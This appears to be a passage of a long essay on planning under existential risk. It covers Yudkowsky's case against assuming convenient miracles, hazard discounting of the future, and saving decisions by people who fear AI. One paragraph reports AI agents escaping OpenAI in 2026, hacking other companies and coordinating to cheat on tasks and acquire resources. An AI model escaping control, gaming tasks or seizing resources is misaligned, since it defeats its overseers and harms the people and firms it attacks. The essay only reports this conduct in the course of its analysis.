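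His main argument is that if people survive, it will probably be because something went unexpectedly well in a way nobody had specified, and because some people had the resources and clear heads to use it. They would have these only if they had kept working on the situation as it really was. He thinks the surprise is much less likely to be the particular one that somebody's plan requires.

Some invented numbers make this exact. Let E be a favourable assumption with a 5% chance of being true. Plan A depends entirely on E, while plan B is general readiness:

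| | Chance of success if E holds | Chance of success if E is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 80% | 0% | 4% |
| **Plan B** | 10% | 6% | 6.2% |

A planner who assumes E will choose plan A, which is eight times as likely to succeed if E holds, even though plan B is more likely to succeed overall. E has only a 5% chance of holding, so plan A's lead of 70 percentage points in that case adds just 3.5 points to its side of the overall comparison. Plan B's lead of 6 points if E is false adds 5.7 to its side. About 92% of plan B's successes come in futures where E is false, which the planner has stopped considering.

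Her mistake is to treat one favourable state as if it were all the winnable states. Plan B fails 94% of the time when E is false, so it would be fair to call it "doomed" in conversation, but the remaining 6% makes it the better choice. If plan B had no chance without E, it would succeed only 0.5% of the time overall, and she would be right to choose plan A. The two plans break even when plan B's chance without E is about 3.7%.

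She can't rule out plan A just because E is improbable, either. If the other figures stay the same, plan A becomes the better choice once the probability of E reaches about 8%. A plan that is unlikely to succeed can still be the best one available, but she has to compare it with the alternatives to know that.

In principle, this argument refutes the rule "assume whatever your plan needs", but not the careful form of the first position. The two-condition proof doesn't apply to the choice between plans A and B, because that choice changes the odds of survival. In such cases, a careful holder of the first position uses the full sum, which here favours plan B.

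People can prepare for a surprise without knowing what it will be. Yudkowsky gave an example in a September 2021 conversation with anonymous participants, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He did not know which technical idea might work, but he thought that taking advantage of any breakthrough would plausibly require trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results. As far as he could tell, nobody had that capability, so he wanted to build it straight away.

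He also wished that AI companies would let researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing pay or promotion. Even after a breakthrough, the remaining work would take time. If a company became secretive only in the last few months, its rivals would already have nearly everything they needed to build AGI.

Yudkowsky also says that most surprises make things worse. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes earlier than they expected, and it rarely flies perfectly on half the fuel. This is consistent with preparing for good surprises. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of success and is about to get news that has a 90% chance of reducing that to zero and a 10% chance of raising it to 10%. The average is still 1%, but the group can succeed only if the news is good.

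### An opening that MIRI had not expected

An exchange from MIRI's own history is a small test of this argument. A participant in the 2021 conversation asked whether it was hopeless to push for public fear of AI research to make every project harder. Yudkowsky didn't dismiss the idea completely, but he asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. He also doubted that anyone could steer the public's reaction. Officials might conclude that their own government had to build AGI first.

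In 2023 the public and policymakers were more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's call for an international halt to large AI training runs, and for a week it was the magazine's most visited page. The day after it appeared, he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it.

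In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI moved policy and public communication ahead of research, partly because of this reception and partly because it had become even less hopeful about a technical solution. It still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but it knew of no plan with a better chance. The following year, *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) included among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

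This fits Yudkowsky's claim that hope tends to come from an unexpected direction. A group that had relied entirely on one technical assumption would probably have found it harder to change course. The episode fits less well with his idea of readiness, because in 2021 he wanted a discreet research team, but the opening in 2023 required public argument. MIRI did already have a body of writing from 2021 and 2022 that explained its views, and it was willing to drop a failed strategy. So far it has found only an opening, since no government has agreed to the halt it wants.

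### Assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky's second argument is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome possibility, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they assume it is false. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a future that has only a 0.24% chance of happening (0.3⁵).

He had dramatised the habit years earlier in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between an investor, Amber, and a security expert, Coral. Amber has put money into drones that will buy and sell goods on their own, and the project's head sees no need to worry about people tricking the drones out of their cash. Coral puts the odds against a secure product at about a million to one. Amber wonders whether she should condition on everything Coral says being false, since she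 will probably lose if it is true.

Amber does this whenever victory starts to seem unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine somebody doing it once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but calls doing it more often "sheer madness". The trouble is that Amber adopts an assumption because the alternative is unpleasant, which has no bearing on how probable the assumption is or how many others she has already made. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, a post about people planning their way through puzzles, describes an even worse habit, in which the planner finds reasons to think her assumption was never questionable.

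The 0.24% figure depends on the assumptions being independent. If the first has a 30% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones are true, there is a 7.2% chance that all five are true. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating stages as independent in *the multiple stage fallacy*. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. After four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the estimate of his chance of getting through the fifth should rise.

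A plan whose assumptions are very unlikely to all hold may still be the best one available. The problem is that each new assumption excludes futures in which the planner could have succeeded. Suppose a plan needs all five of the independent 30% assumptions and works 80% of the time when they hold. It succeeds 0.19% of the time. A plan that needs only one of them, and works just 1% of the time when that one holds, is better because it succeeds 0.3% of the time.

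But if nobody can survive unless all five assumptions are true, the feeble plan cannot work without the other four, and the planner loses nothing by assuming them. Ladish can therefore defend working on one part of a plan whose other parts will probably fail. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* he distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction.

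A planner can check which kind of assumption she is making by asking whether there is any way to succeed if it is false. Amber's assumption fails this test because, as Coral points out, she could try to get another drone project started under somebody with an unusual talent for security. That would be very hard, but it could succeed even if Coral is right, and Amber would never look for it if she assumed that Coral was wrong.

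Compounding is therefore a reason to keep track of one's assumptions, but it doesn't refute the first position. The mathematics doesn't support the rule of making only one assumption either. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 59% chance of all being true, while a single assumption might have a one-in-a-thousand chance. One commenter on Ladish's post found the rule plausible but was "slightly philosophically confused" about it. The rule's value is probably practical, since someone who may make only one such assumption in her life will at least choose it carefully.

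Yudkowsky's and Ladish's sides may also disagree less than they seem to. When a reader asked how a dignified strategy differs from a clever scheme, another participant replied that a good idea should work in a wide range of scenarios or, failing that, depend on a single miracle that is unusually likely.

### Promising schemes in untested domains

Yudkowsky's third argument is that early estimates of success are too high in complicated, untested domains. He says that a scheme in such a domain that seems at first analysis to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life. Even a scheme that he personally thought should definitely work might have only a 50% chance. He is thinking of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He expects it to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, only worse, because nobody could fully test the system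 before having to face the forces that might break it.

These steep discounts are easier to justify if a scheme has many steps that must all succeed. If there are ten independent steps and the inventor gives each a 91% chance, the whole scheme should have a 39% chance of working. But if the true chance of each step is 60%, the scheme has only about a 0.6% chance. Even if the inventor is practically certain of every step, a true chance of 93% per step gives the scheme a 48% chance.

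However, overconfidence doesn't always change which plan is best. Halving every estimate in the earlier example lowers plan A to 2% and plan B to 3.1%, so plan B is still ahead. The order changes only if the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Plan A is more likely to have the larger error if it is a long chain of steps designed in advance, since plan B lets people respond to problems as they appear.

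But general readiness is an untested plan too. Its 6% chance of success without E is the kind of first estimate that Yudkowsky tells people to distrust. If the true figure is 2% and plan A's figures are accurate, plan A is better after all. His third argument gives planners a good reason to doubt their numbers, but they cannot use it to choose between the plans, and it does not undermine the logic of the first position.

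### Harm in the futures nobody is counting

The fourth argument is that desperate schemes usually make things worse. Yudkowsky blames how people arrive at them, because someone who answers every objection with "well, if not, we're all doomed anyway" will not notice when an objection is right. He adds that such schemes drain resources from people who are still trying to deal with the world as it is.

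Suppose other people's efforts give humanity a 6% chance of survival whether or not E is true. A drastic scheme would raise that to 80% if E is true. If E is false, the scheme would alienate governments whose help those other people need, and cut the chance to 2%. If E has a 5% probability, the overall chance of survival with the scheme is 5.9% (4% plus 1.9%), slightly lower than without it. The planner who assumes E sees only a rise from 6% to 80%, because all the damage happens in futures she has decided not to count.

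A commenter on Ladish's post thought this especially dangerous when different people commit to different plans. If ten groups each rely on a different assumption, and at most one can be true, at least nine groups are doing the damage with no benefit.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to honesty. His imaginary reader proposes lying about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and attract resources. Yudkowsky replies that if an unexpected chance did appear, people would have to coordinate quickly to use it, and nobody would have a reason to believe those who had been lying. A lie that might help the liar's existing plan would therefore spoil chances she has not thought of yet.

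Yudkowsky even argues that his pessimism makes him a relatively safe person to be around. A drastic act is sure to do harm, and it does good only if it works. Since he expects every such act to fail, he has no reason to commit one. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he writes. Someone who assumes her scheme will work lacks this restraint, and so does a pessimist who thinks ordinary methods are hopeless but trusts one extreme plan. Yudkowsky accepts that some of his admirers may not be as safe as he is, and says he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows.

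An unlikely assumption can hurt the person who makes it even when it harms nobody else. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because success would be immensely valuable. As evidence against time travel accumulates, he keeps assuming it is possible instead of reducing his ambitions and perhaps inventing flying cars. He reasons as if all outcomes without a time machine were equally bad, as they might be in a catastrophe, but he could still do something worthwhile without one.

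Where a scheme does harm of this kind, the planner cannot justify leaving the unfavourable futures out of her calculation, because her choice affects what happens in them. In such cases the fourth argument is as decisive as the first. But whether desperate schemes usually do harm is a question of fact, and Yudkowsky supports his answer mainly with a generalisation about the people who invent them. Someone with a cheap, reversible scheme that doesn't interfere with anyone else could accept his whole argument and still go ahead.

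### If failure is not nearly certain

Yudkowsky's logic doesn't depend on his pessimism. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejects that pessimism. In 2023 he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities working on the danger stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He called this outcome "success without dignity".

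He admitted that his picture of it was vague and that many people would think it wishful. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to keep safe with fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous and having people check the arguments. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones and help people find a lasting solution to alignment, persuade governments of the danger, or fix the security holes that a hostile AI would need.

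Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has safe systems at that level, it might be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it dangerous ambitions, or a few hostile systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If each had a 49% chance and they were independent, all three would be false about 13% of the time, consistent with his "better than 10%". He did not derive his figure this way. The same calculation with an 80% chance for each objection gives less than 1%, so most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about AI.

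Karnofsky had hoped that simple safeguards might make it too hard for AIs of about human ability to coordinate against people. Events in 2026 count against that hope. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and in July began hacking other companies. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. But Karnofsky thinks most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and he expected the handling of AI to look the same. A frightening failure that people survive is compatible with both men's forecasts.

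If Karnofsky is right, the case against assuming E becomes stronger. Suppose ordinary work succeeds 15% of the time whether or not E is true. Plan A's 4% looks much worse against that 15% than it did against plan B's 6.2%. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's despair has even more reason to take his advice about false assumptions, because a false assumption could lead them to overlook more futures in which they could succeed.

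On this view, general readiness requires a different kind of work. Karnofsky thinks many ordinary things improve the odds, including safety standards, computer security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He disagrees with a common attitude that only a miracle can help and that nothing therefore matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with new ideas. He suspects that some people prefer to wait for a miracle because they dislike public relations and would rather do research.

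## Position three: discount the future by the chance that it never arrives

General readiness usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. A planner who follows Yudkowsky's advice and plans for the world she expects must still decide what a benefit in twenty-five years is worth to her today. The standard answer in economics is to multiply its value by the chance that anybody will be there to enjoy it.

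### A hopeful plan with less patience

The method goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Yaari wrote about people who don't know when they will die, but the reasoning is the same if everybody dies at once.

Suppose a planner consumes cₜ in year t and gets utility u(cₜ) from it. Even in a safe world she might care a little less about later years, so let β be the factor by which she scales down utility for each year she has to wait. This is her discount factor, and it equals 1 if she is perfectly patient. Now add a catastrophe with the same hazard rate h every year. Assume that she cannot affect h, and that nothing counts after the catastrophe. She reaches year t with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, and if she doesn't reach it, that year adds nothing. Her expected utility is therefore:

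EU = Σ (1 − h)ᵗ × βᵗ × u(cₜ) = Σ [β(1 − h)]ᵗ × u(cₜ)

She would maximise the right-hand side in a world with no catastrophe if her discount factor were β(1 − h) instead of β. If the hazard changes over time, she multiplies each year's utility by the chance of reaching that year.

This partly supports people who plan on survival. A plan for a future in which nothing goes wrong has the right form, but it gives too much weight to later years. Someone who plans on survival uses an annual discount factor of β, but at a hazard of 3% a year she should use 0.97 × β. This correction reduces the present value of a payoff by 3% if it is due next year and by about 60% if it is due in thirty years.

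The equivalence also fails when her acts change h. Suppose she is perfectly patient and each year is worth 1 to her. At a steady 3% hazard, her whole future is worth 0.97/0.03, or about 32 years. If she gave up 2% of the value of every year to cut the hazard to 2%, her future would be worth 0.98 × (0.98/0.02), or about 48 years. A planner who had fixed her discount factor at 0.97 would count only the 2% sacrifice and refuse.

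### When to stop saving

Savings that earn 5% a year after inflation grow to 4.32 times their original value in thirty years. Nadia thinks the hazard, the chance of catastrophe, is 3% a year, so she has a 40% chance of being there to spend the money, and each unit she saves has an expected value of 1.73. At a 5% hazard, the chance falls to 21% and the expected value to 0.93, less than the 1 she would get by spending the unit now. The break-even hazard is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8% a year, which leaves a 23% chance of lasting thirty years.

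A saver would stop abruptly at 4.8% only if every extra unit were worth the same to her however much she already had. But for most people a second holiday matters less than a first, and having nothing to live on at seventy is very bad. Suppose the saver is perfectly patient, each doubling of her spending adds the same amount of utility, and she is dividing money between today and a date thirty years away. She should save half if there is no danger, 29% at a 3% hazard, and still 18% at 5%.

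These figures can also be used to check the rule of thumb in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, which is to save a percentage of the normal amount equal to the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. If that chance is 40%, under the rule this saver would put away 20% of her money, but the best amount is 29%. That is 57% of normal saving rather than 40%, because the less she saves, the more each saved unit would matter to her if she lived to need it. If the value of extra spending fell faster than these figures assume, the best amount to save would be higher still.

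Another kind of risk aversion has the opposite effect. In Yaari's model the danger adds exactly h to the discount rate, however cautious the planner is. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, traces this to the assumptions that the value of a life is the sum of each year's utility and that people are neutral about gambles over that sum. Suppose someone has an even chance of living one year or two. She can have 6 units of utility and then 2, or 4 and then 6. Both plans have an expected total of 7, but the first gives her 6 or 8 and the second gives her 4 or 10. If she dislikes risk in her lifetime total, she will choose the first plan, which puts the better year first.

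Bommier shows that people like this discount the future by more than the hazard, even if they have no other reason to be impatient. The two models can fit the same behaviour while the danger is constant, but they predict different behaviour when it changes. Yaari's formula may therefore understate how much a frightened person ought to bring forward.

The value of money also varies among the futures in which people survive. In January 2026, Elon Musk advised people not to worry about saving for retirement. Pujol (2026) points out in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite* that Musk's reason was an expectation of prosperity, not of their deaths. He expects what Fortune calls "high universal income", which would free people from having to earn a living, though he also warns of unrest and a crisis of meaning. If half of Nadia's surviving futures were so rich that extra money added nothing, a unit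 saved would have an expected value of only 0.86 (20% of 4.32), and she should spend it.

Money might also buy far more in the future than it does now. In the discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one participant responded to the claim that people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar today instead of waiting until after 2050. If $1,000 could become $1,000,000 by 2040, with much better things to spend it on, the participant would rather save it, though it was very unclear whether capital would still be worth anything. Even a small chance of such a future can greatly raise the expected value of saving. If one percentage point of probability moves from Nadia's ordinary futures to one in which a saved unit is worth 100, the expected value of saving rises from 0.86 to 1.82.

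So a saver needs to know more than the chance of survival. *You can't really bet on doom* makes the similar point that different catastrophes can call for contradictory financial responses. A nuclear war might leave nobody to repay you, but a gradual loss of human control could come with an economic boom.

### What the whole future is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, by the same arithmetic, a high risk of extinction usually weakens the case that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable. This is surprising because many people who want to prevent extinction believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is that valuable, and the first belief seems to support the second.

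His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r, and assumes that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 centuries. The 20% risk is about 0.22% a year, far below Nadia's 3%.

An act that reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that may follow. The act is therefore worth f × r × v/r, and r cancels to leave fv. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. In this model, a pessimist has no more reason than an optimist to cut the risk by a given fraction, and neither can gain more than the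 value of one century by acting.

It might be fairer to compare cuts of the same absolute size, since going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. This comparison weakens the pessimist's case further. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds half a year to the expected future when the risk is 20%, and 50 years when it is 0.2%. The gain is smaller at high risk because people who survive one very dangerous century face more of them, so their expected future is shorter.

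Thorstad then makes the model more generous. The value of each century might grow in proportion to time, or to time squared, or an act might reduce the risk in every future century at once. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in each case:

| Model | Value of the cut | At 20% risk per century | At 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every century worth the same** | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
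| **Linear growth in value** | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| **Quadratic growth in value** | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| **No growth, but risk falls in every century** | [f/(1 − f)] × v/r | 0.56v | 56v |

Growth raises everyone's figure, but it raises the optimist's far more. With cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation settling space in all directions, the pessimist's figure reaches about 60v. Thorstad doubts that such growth would start soon enough or last long enough to matter.

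One modification does rescue the pessimist. The risk might be high for N centuries and then fall to a low level for good, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils". If V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The first term never exceeds one century, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. At 20% risk during the perilous period, Thorstad gets these values for a 10% relative cut:

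| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| **0.1%** | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| **0.01%** | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should try very hard to survive the weekend. The other faces it for a year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, so it makes more sense for her to enjoy the time she has.

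The formula also shows that higher risk can make prevention more valuable, which Thorstad's summary can make easy to miss. The factor r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r equals 1/N. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, a relative cut therefore becomes more valuable as the risk rises, until it reaches about 50% per century. If the period lasts only one century, a relative cut keeps becoming more valuable however high the risk rises, and an absolute cut is worth the same at any level of risk. Pessimism therefore weakens the case for prevention only when it extends to the centuries after this one.

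So the dispute depends on whether safety will follow, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting it are weak. One reason is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little detail on how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. For instance, greater international unity would make governments count everyone's survival, not just their own citizens'. But several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so their governments could come to see the problem as at most about twenty times as important.

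Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which societies gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer, and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the risks that worry pessimists most come more from technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The model's conclusion also depends on societies spending the right amount, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague that somebody could carry there.

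These objections are fair, but Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most to many of his targets. People who fear AI often expect superintelligence either to end civilisation or to make it secure, so the time of perils would last decades. He mentions this argument in a footnote and says the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. His models show how much their case depends on it. Anyone who expects steerable superintelligence to bring only another round of dangers should value reaching it much less than they do.

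Many philosophers dislike the idea that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. Thorstad says that people can resist giving the far future enormous weight without defending this idea, because a high enough risk of extinction discounts the far future by itself.

### Does admitting the danger weaken the case for preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it.

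In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in any period and humanity has a chance M of dying out. A purely selfish person uses a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everybody else. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can make up for her own death by having children. If the population is constant, m then drops out and her discount factor is 1 − M. Having children can't make up for extinction, so M stays in the discount factor for selfish people, families and governments alike.

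People in the model act on what they believe M to be. If they come to believe it is higher, they become less patient and less willing to pay for anything that takes time to produce benefits. Growiec and Prettner expect them to spend less on prevention too, which would raise the danger and make people even less patient.

They allow one exception, for cases where people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. But hardly anyone would pay for prevention without believing this, so the exception covers nearly every case the paradox is supposed to be about. A higher M always makes an ordinary investment less attractive, because the investment pays off only if people survive. The benefit of prevention comes from lowering M, so somebody who thinks M is already zero has no reason to buy any.

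A numerical example separates the two effects. Suppose each year of civilisation is worth 1, the yearly risk is constant, and people discount the future by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to extinction. They can buy a measure that lowers the risk this year only:

| Yearly risk | Value of surviving this year | Gain from halving this year's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
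| **0%** | 50 | 0 | nothing to cut |
| **0.1%** | 47.7 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **1%** | 33.6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| **3%** | 20.2 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **10%** | 8.5 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Growiec and Prettner are right that a more dangerous world has a less valuable future, since the value of surviving the year falls steadily as the risk rises. But the gain from halving the risk grows with the risk, because halving a larger risk prevents more catastrophes. The gain shrinks as the risk rises only when a measure removes a fixed amount of risk, and even then people who believe in a small risk will pay more than people who believe in none. In Thorstad's simple model, a proportional cut had the same value at every level of risk because the model included no other discounting. With any other discounting, pessimists have more reason to pay for the same proportional cut.

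The third column applies if one source accounts for most of the risk and a treaty would halve it. If there are dozens of sources and a measure deals with only a small one, the last column is closer and the paradox holds.

The discount also applies to prevention that works slowly. At a risk of 10% a year, a programme that needs twenty-five years to have any effect has only a 7% chance of reaching that point before catastrophe strikes. A pessimist therefore has good reason to prefer quick measures to slow ones, but it doesn't follow that she has little reason to attempt prevention at all.

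Growiec and Prettner want institutions that commit people to looking further ahead, such as binding treaties on weapons and coordination on AI safety. They don't recommend keeping quiet about the danger, but they suggest that only a convincing remedy, such as a pause in dangerous AI development, could counteract the impatience. This fits the table, where the incentive is strongest for people who hear both that the risk is high and that something would halve it.

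### Do frightened people save less?

If people discount by the hazard, they should save less when they think a catastrophe is more likely. The best evidence comes from the Cold War. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989, the share who said so had fallen to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant hazard of 6.7% a year. Anyone who believed that, and expected a world war to end everything, put the hazard well above the 4.8% at which a risk-neutral saver stops saving.

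The economist Joel Slemrod first looked for the effect in American data. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard model of saving. He based one measure on the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move its hands to show how close they think a nuclear conflict is, and another on press coverage. All the versions indicated that a greater threat went with considerably less private saving, though Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. A single country's history contains only a few swings in nuclear fear, and many other things changed at the same time.

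Slemrod (1990) then compared saving across nineteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1981 and 1984, in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. He found that net private saving was 4.1 points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, holding other influences on saving constant.

That is too large to be the direct effect of those extra worried people. If a tenth of a population had been saving 10% of its income like everybody else and then stopped, the national saving rate would fall by only one percentage point. Perhaps people who did not call war likely were also more nervous in those countries, or perhaps the countries differed in other ways that we can't separate with only nineteen data points.

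Surveys of individuals avoid part of this problem. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and they had smaller changes in saving and less ambitious saving plans. The link remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, which makes general gloominess a less likely explanation.

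This is still a correlation. Having no savings may make people feel more exposed and so more afraid, and no set of controls can rule out every other explanation. The surveys also don't distinguish people who expected to die from people who expected to survive with worthless savings, and hazard discounting applies only to the chance of dying. Together, the three studies make it likely that fear of war reduced saving somewhat, but they don't show that people discounted the future by anything close to the right amount.

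There is also reason to expect a modest effect, because people already seem to discount the future steeply. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, against about 5% in typical models of the whole economy. Adding a 3% hazard makes a large difference at a discount rate of 5% but very little at 33%.

The best recent study of AI and saving concerns job loss rather than extinction. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) draws on a survey of American household heads conducted in December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after controlling for income, age and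 many other factors. The share of all workers who expected this rose from 11% to 21% between the two dates.

This looks like the Cold War result, but it needs a different explanation, because economists would normally expect people who fear unemployment to save more as a precaution. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been in financial difficulty or expecting it soon. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, against 11% of those who could afford as much. These workers may be short of money now, and nothing in the survey suggests that they doubt they will live to spend it later.

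### People who have stopped paying into a pension

Some people apply the hazard to their own lives. In October 2026 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, said on a podcast that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. Asked whether he thought it more likely than not that humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A year earlier, Wong (2025) wrote in *The Atlantic*, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that people with such fears were becoming more panicked and harder to dismiss.

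Whether somebody with these odds should save depends on the risk after the first ten years. If the 50% risk repeats in each later decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for thirty years is 12.5%. A saved unit then has an expected value of 0.54, and a risk-neutral saver should stop saving. If all the risk falls in the first decade, the chance stays at 50% and the unit is worth 2.16, so she should keep saving. An employer who matches contributions one for one doubles both figures, so even the saver who faces the same risk every decade comes out slightly ahead, at 1.08.

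Soares has not applied the same discount to prevention. He doesn't think the catastrophe is inevitable, and he says he does everything he can to stop it. Someone can consistently give up on a pension and work full time on prevention, because the pension is useful only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and the work is an attempt to make it less likely.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had earlier made the same choice after joining the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s as a young analyst of nuclear war. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a passage from his memoir in which he recalls that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven both declined RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. They were in their late twenties, and neither thought they had a chance of collecting on it. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92. His survival doesn't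 prove that his estimate was unreasonable, since luck may have prevented a war. But he was relying on classified estimates of Soviet strength from the "missile gap" years, when Americans wrongly believed they were falling behind, and he treated a low chance of collecting as if it were zero.

Many people who take the danger seriously advise saving anyway. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), the blogger Jeff Kaufman addresses people who expect that by retirement either things will have gone so well that they won't need the money or everyone will be dead. He argues that even for an unusual optimist or pessimist, the chance of wanting money at retirement is large enough to plan for. He also thinks American retirement accounts are less restrictive than they sound, because savers can withdraw money early in several ways.

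Where to keep savings is a separate question from how much to save. A participant in the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* thought it sensible to save less overall when a long life looks less likely. But they argued that a Roth account (an American account funded from taxed income) beats an ordinary one even for somebody certain that the world will end by 2030, because its gains escape capital gains tax. That goes a little too far. Savers can withdraw their own contributions freely, but withdrawing gains early can mean income tax and a 10% penalty, which may cost a high earner more than capital gains tax would have.

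The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends living a mostly normal life, with retirement savings, a career and children if you want them. These keep their value across many possible futures, and a normal life also protects a person's friendships, reputation and peace of mind. Yaari's formula leaves out those benefits, which may be worth more than the interest.

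In the November 2026 forum post *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement*, Annapurna (2026) asked whether others had given up saving or started on their bucket lists. Someone replied that even a person who gives herself an 80% chance of dying within two years should plan for surviving, since she would then have decades left to live. She does need a plan, but not necessarily a normal one. If she faced no risk of death after those two years, a unit saved for thirty years would have an expected value of 0.86. A risk-neutral saver would therefore spend it now, and a saver who gains equally from each doubling of her spending would save 17% of her money instead of half.

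Others suggest saving more than normal. A comment on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* reports this suggestion and points to shares in AI laboratories and chip companies, on the view that stock markets have not priced in the early arrival of AGI. The advice works only if those shares do well in the futures where their owners live to sell them. The seller of OpenAI shares who weighted outcomes by the chance of survival doubted that they would.

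The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment, comes closest to recommending that individuals plan on survival. In *You will be OK*, he writes that if there is a probability X of doom that you cannot control, it is best to focus on the remaining 1 − X. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians lived ordinary lives under the threat of nuclear war. He thinks governments and companies, however, should prepare for the worst. In January 2026 he added that he was offering a working hypothesis for daily life as well as a prediction.

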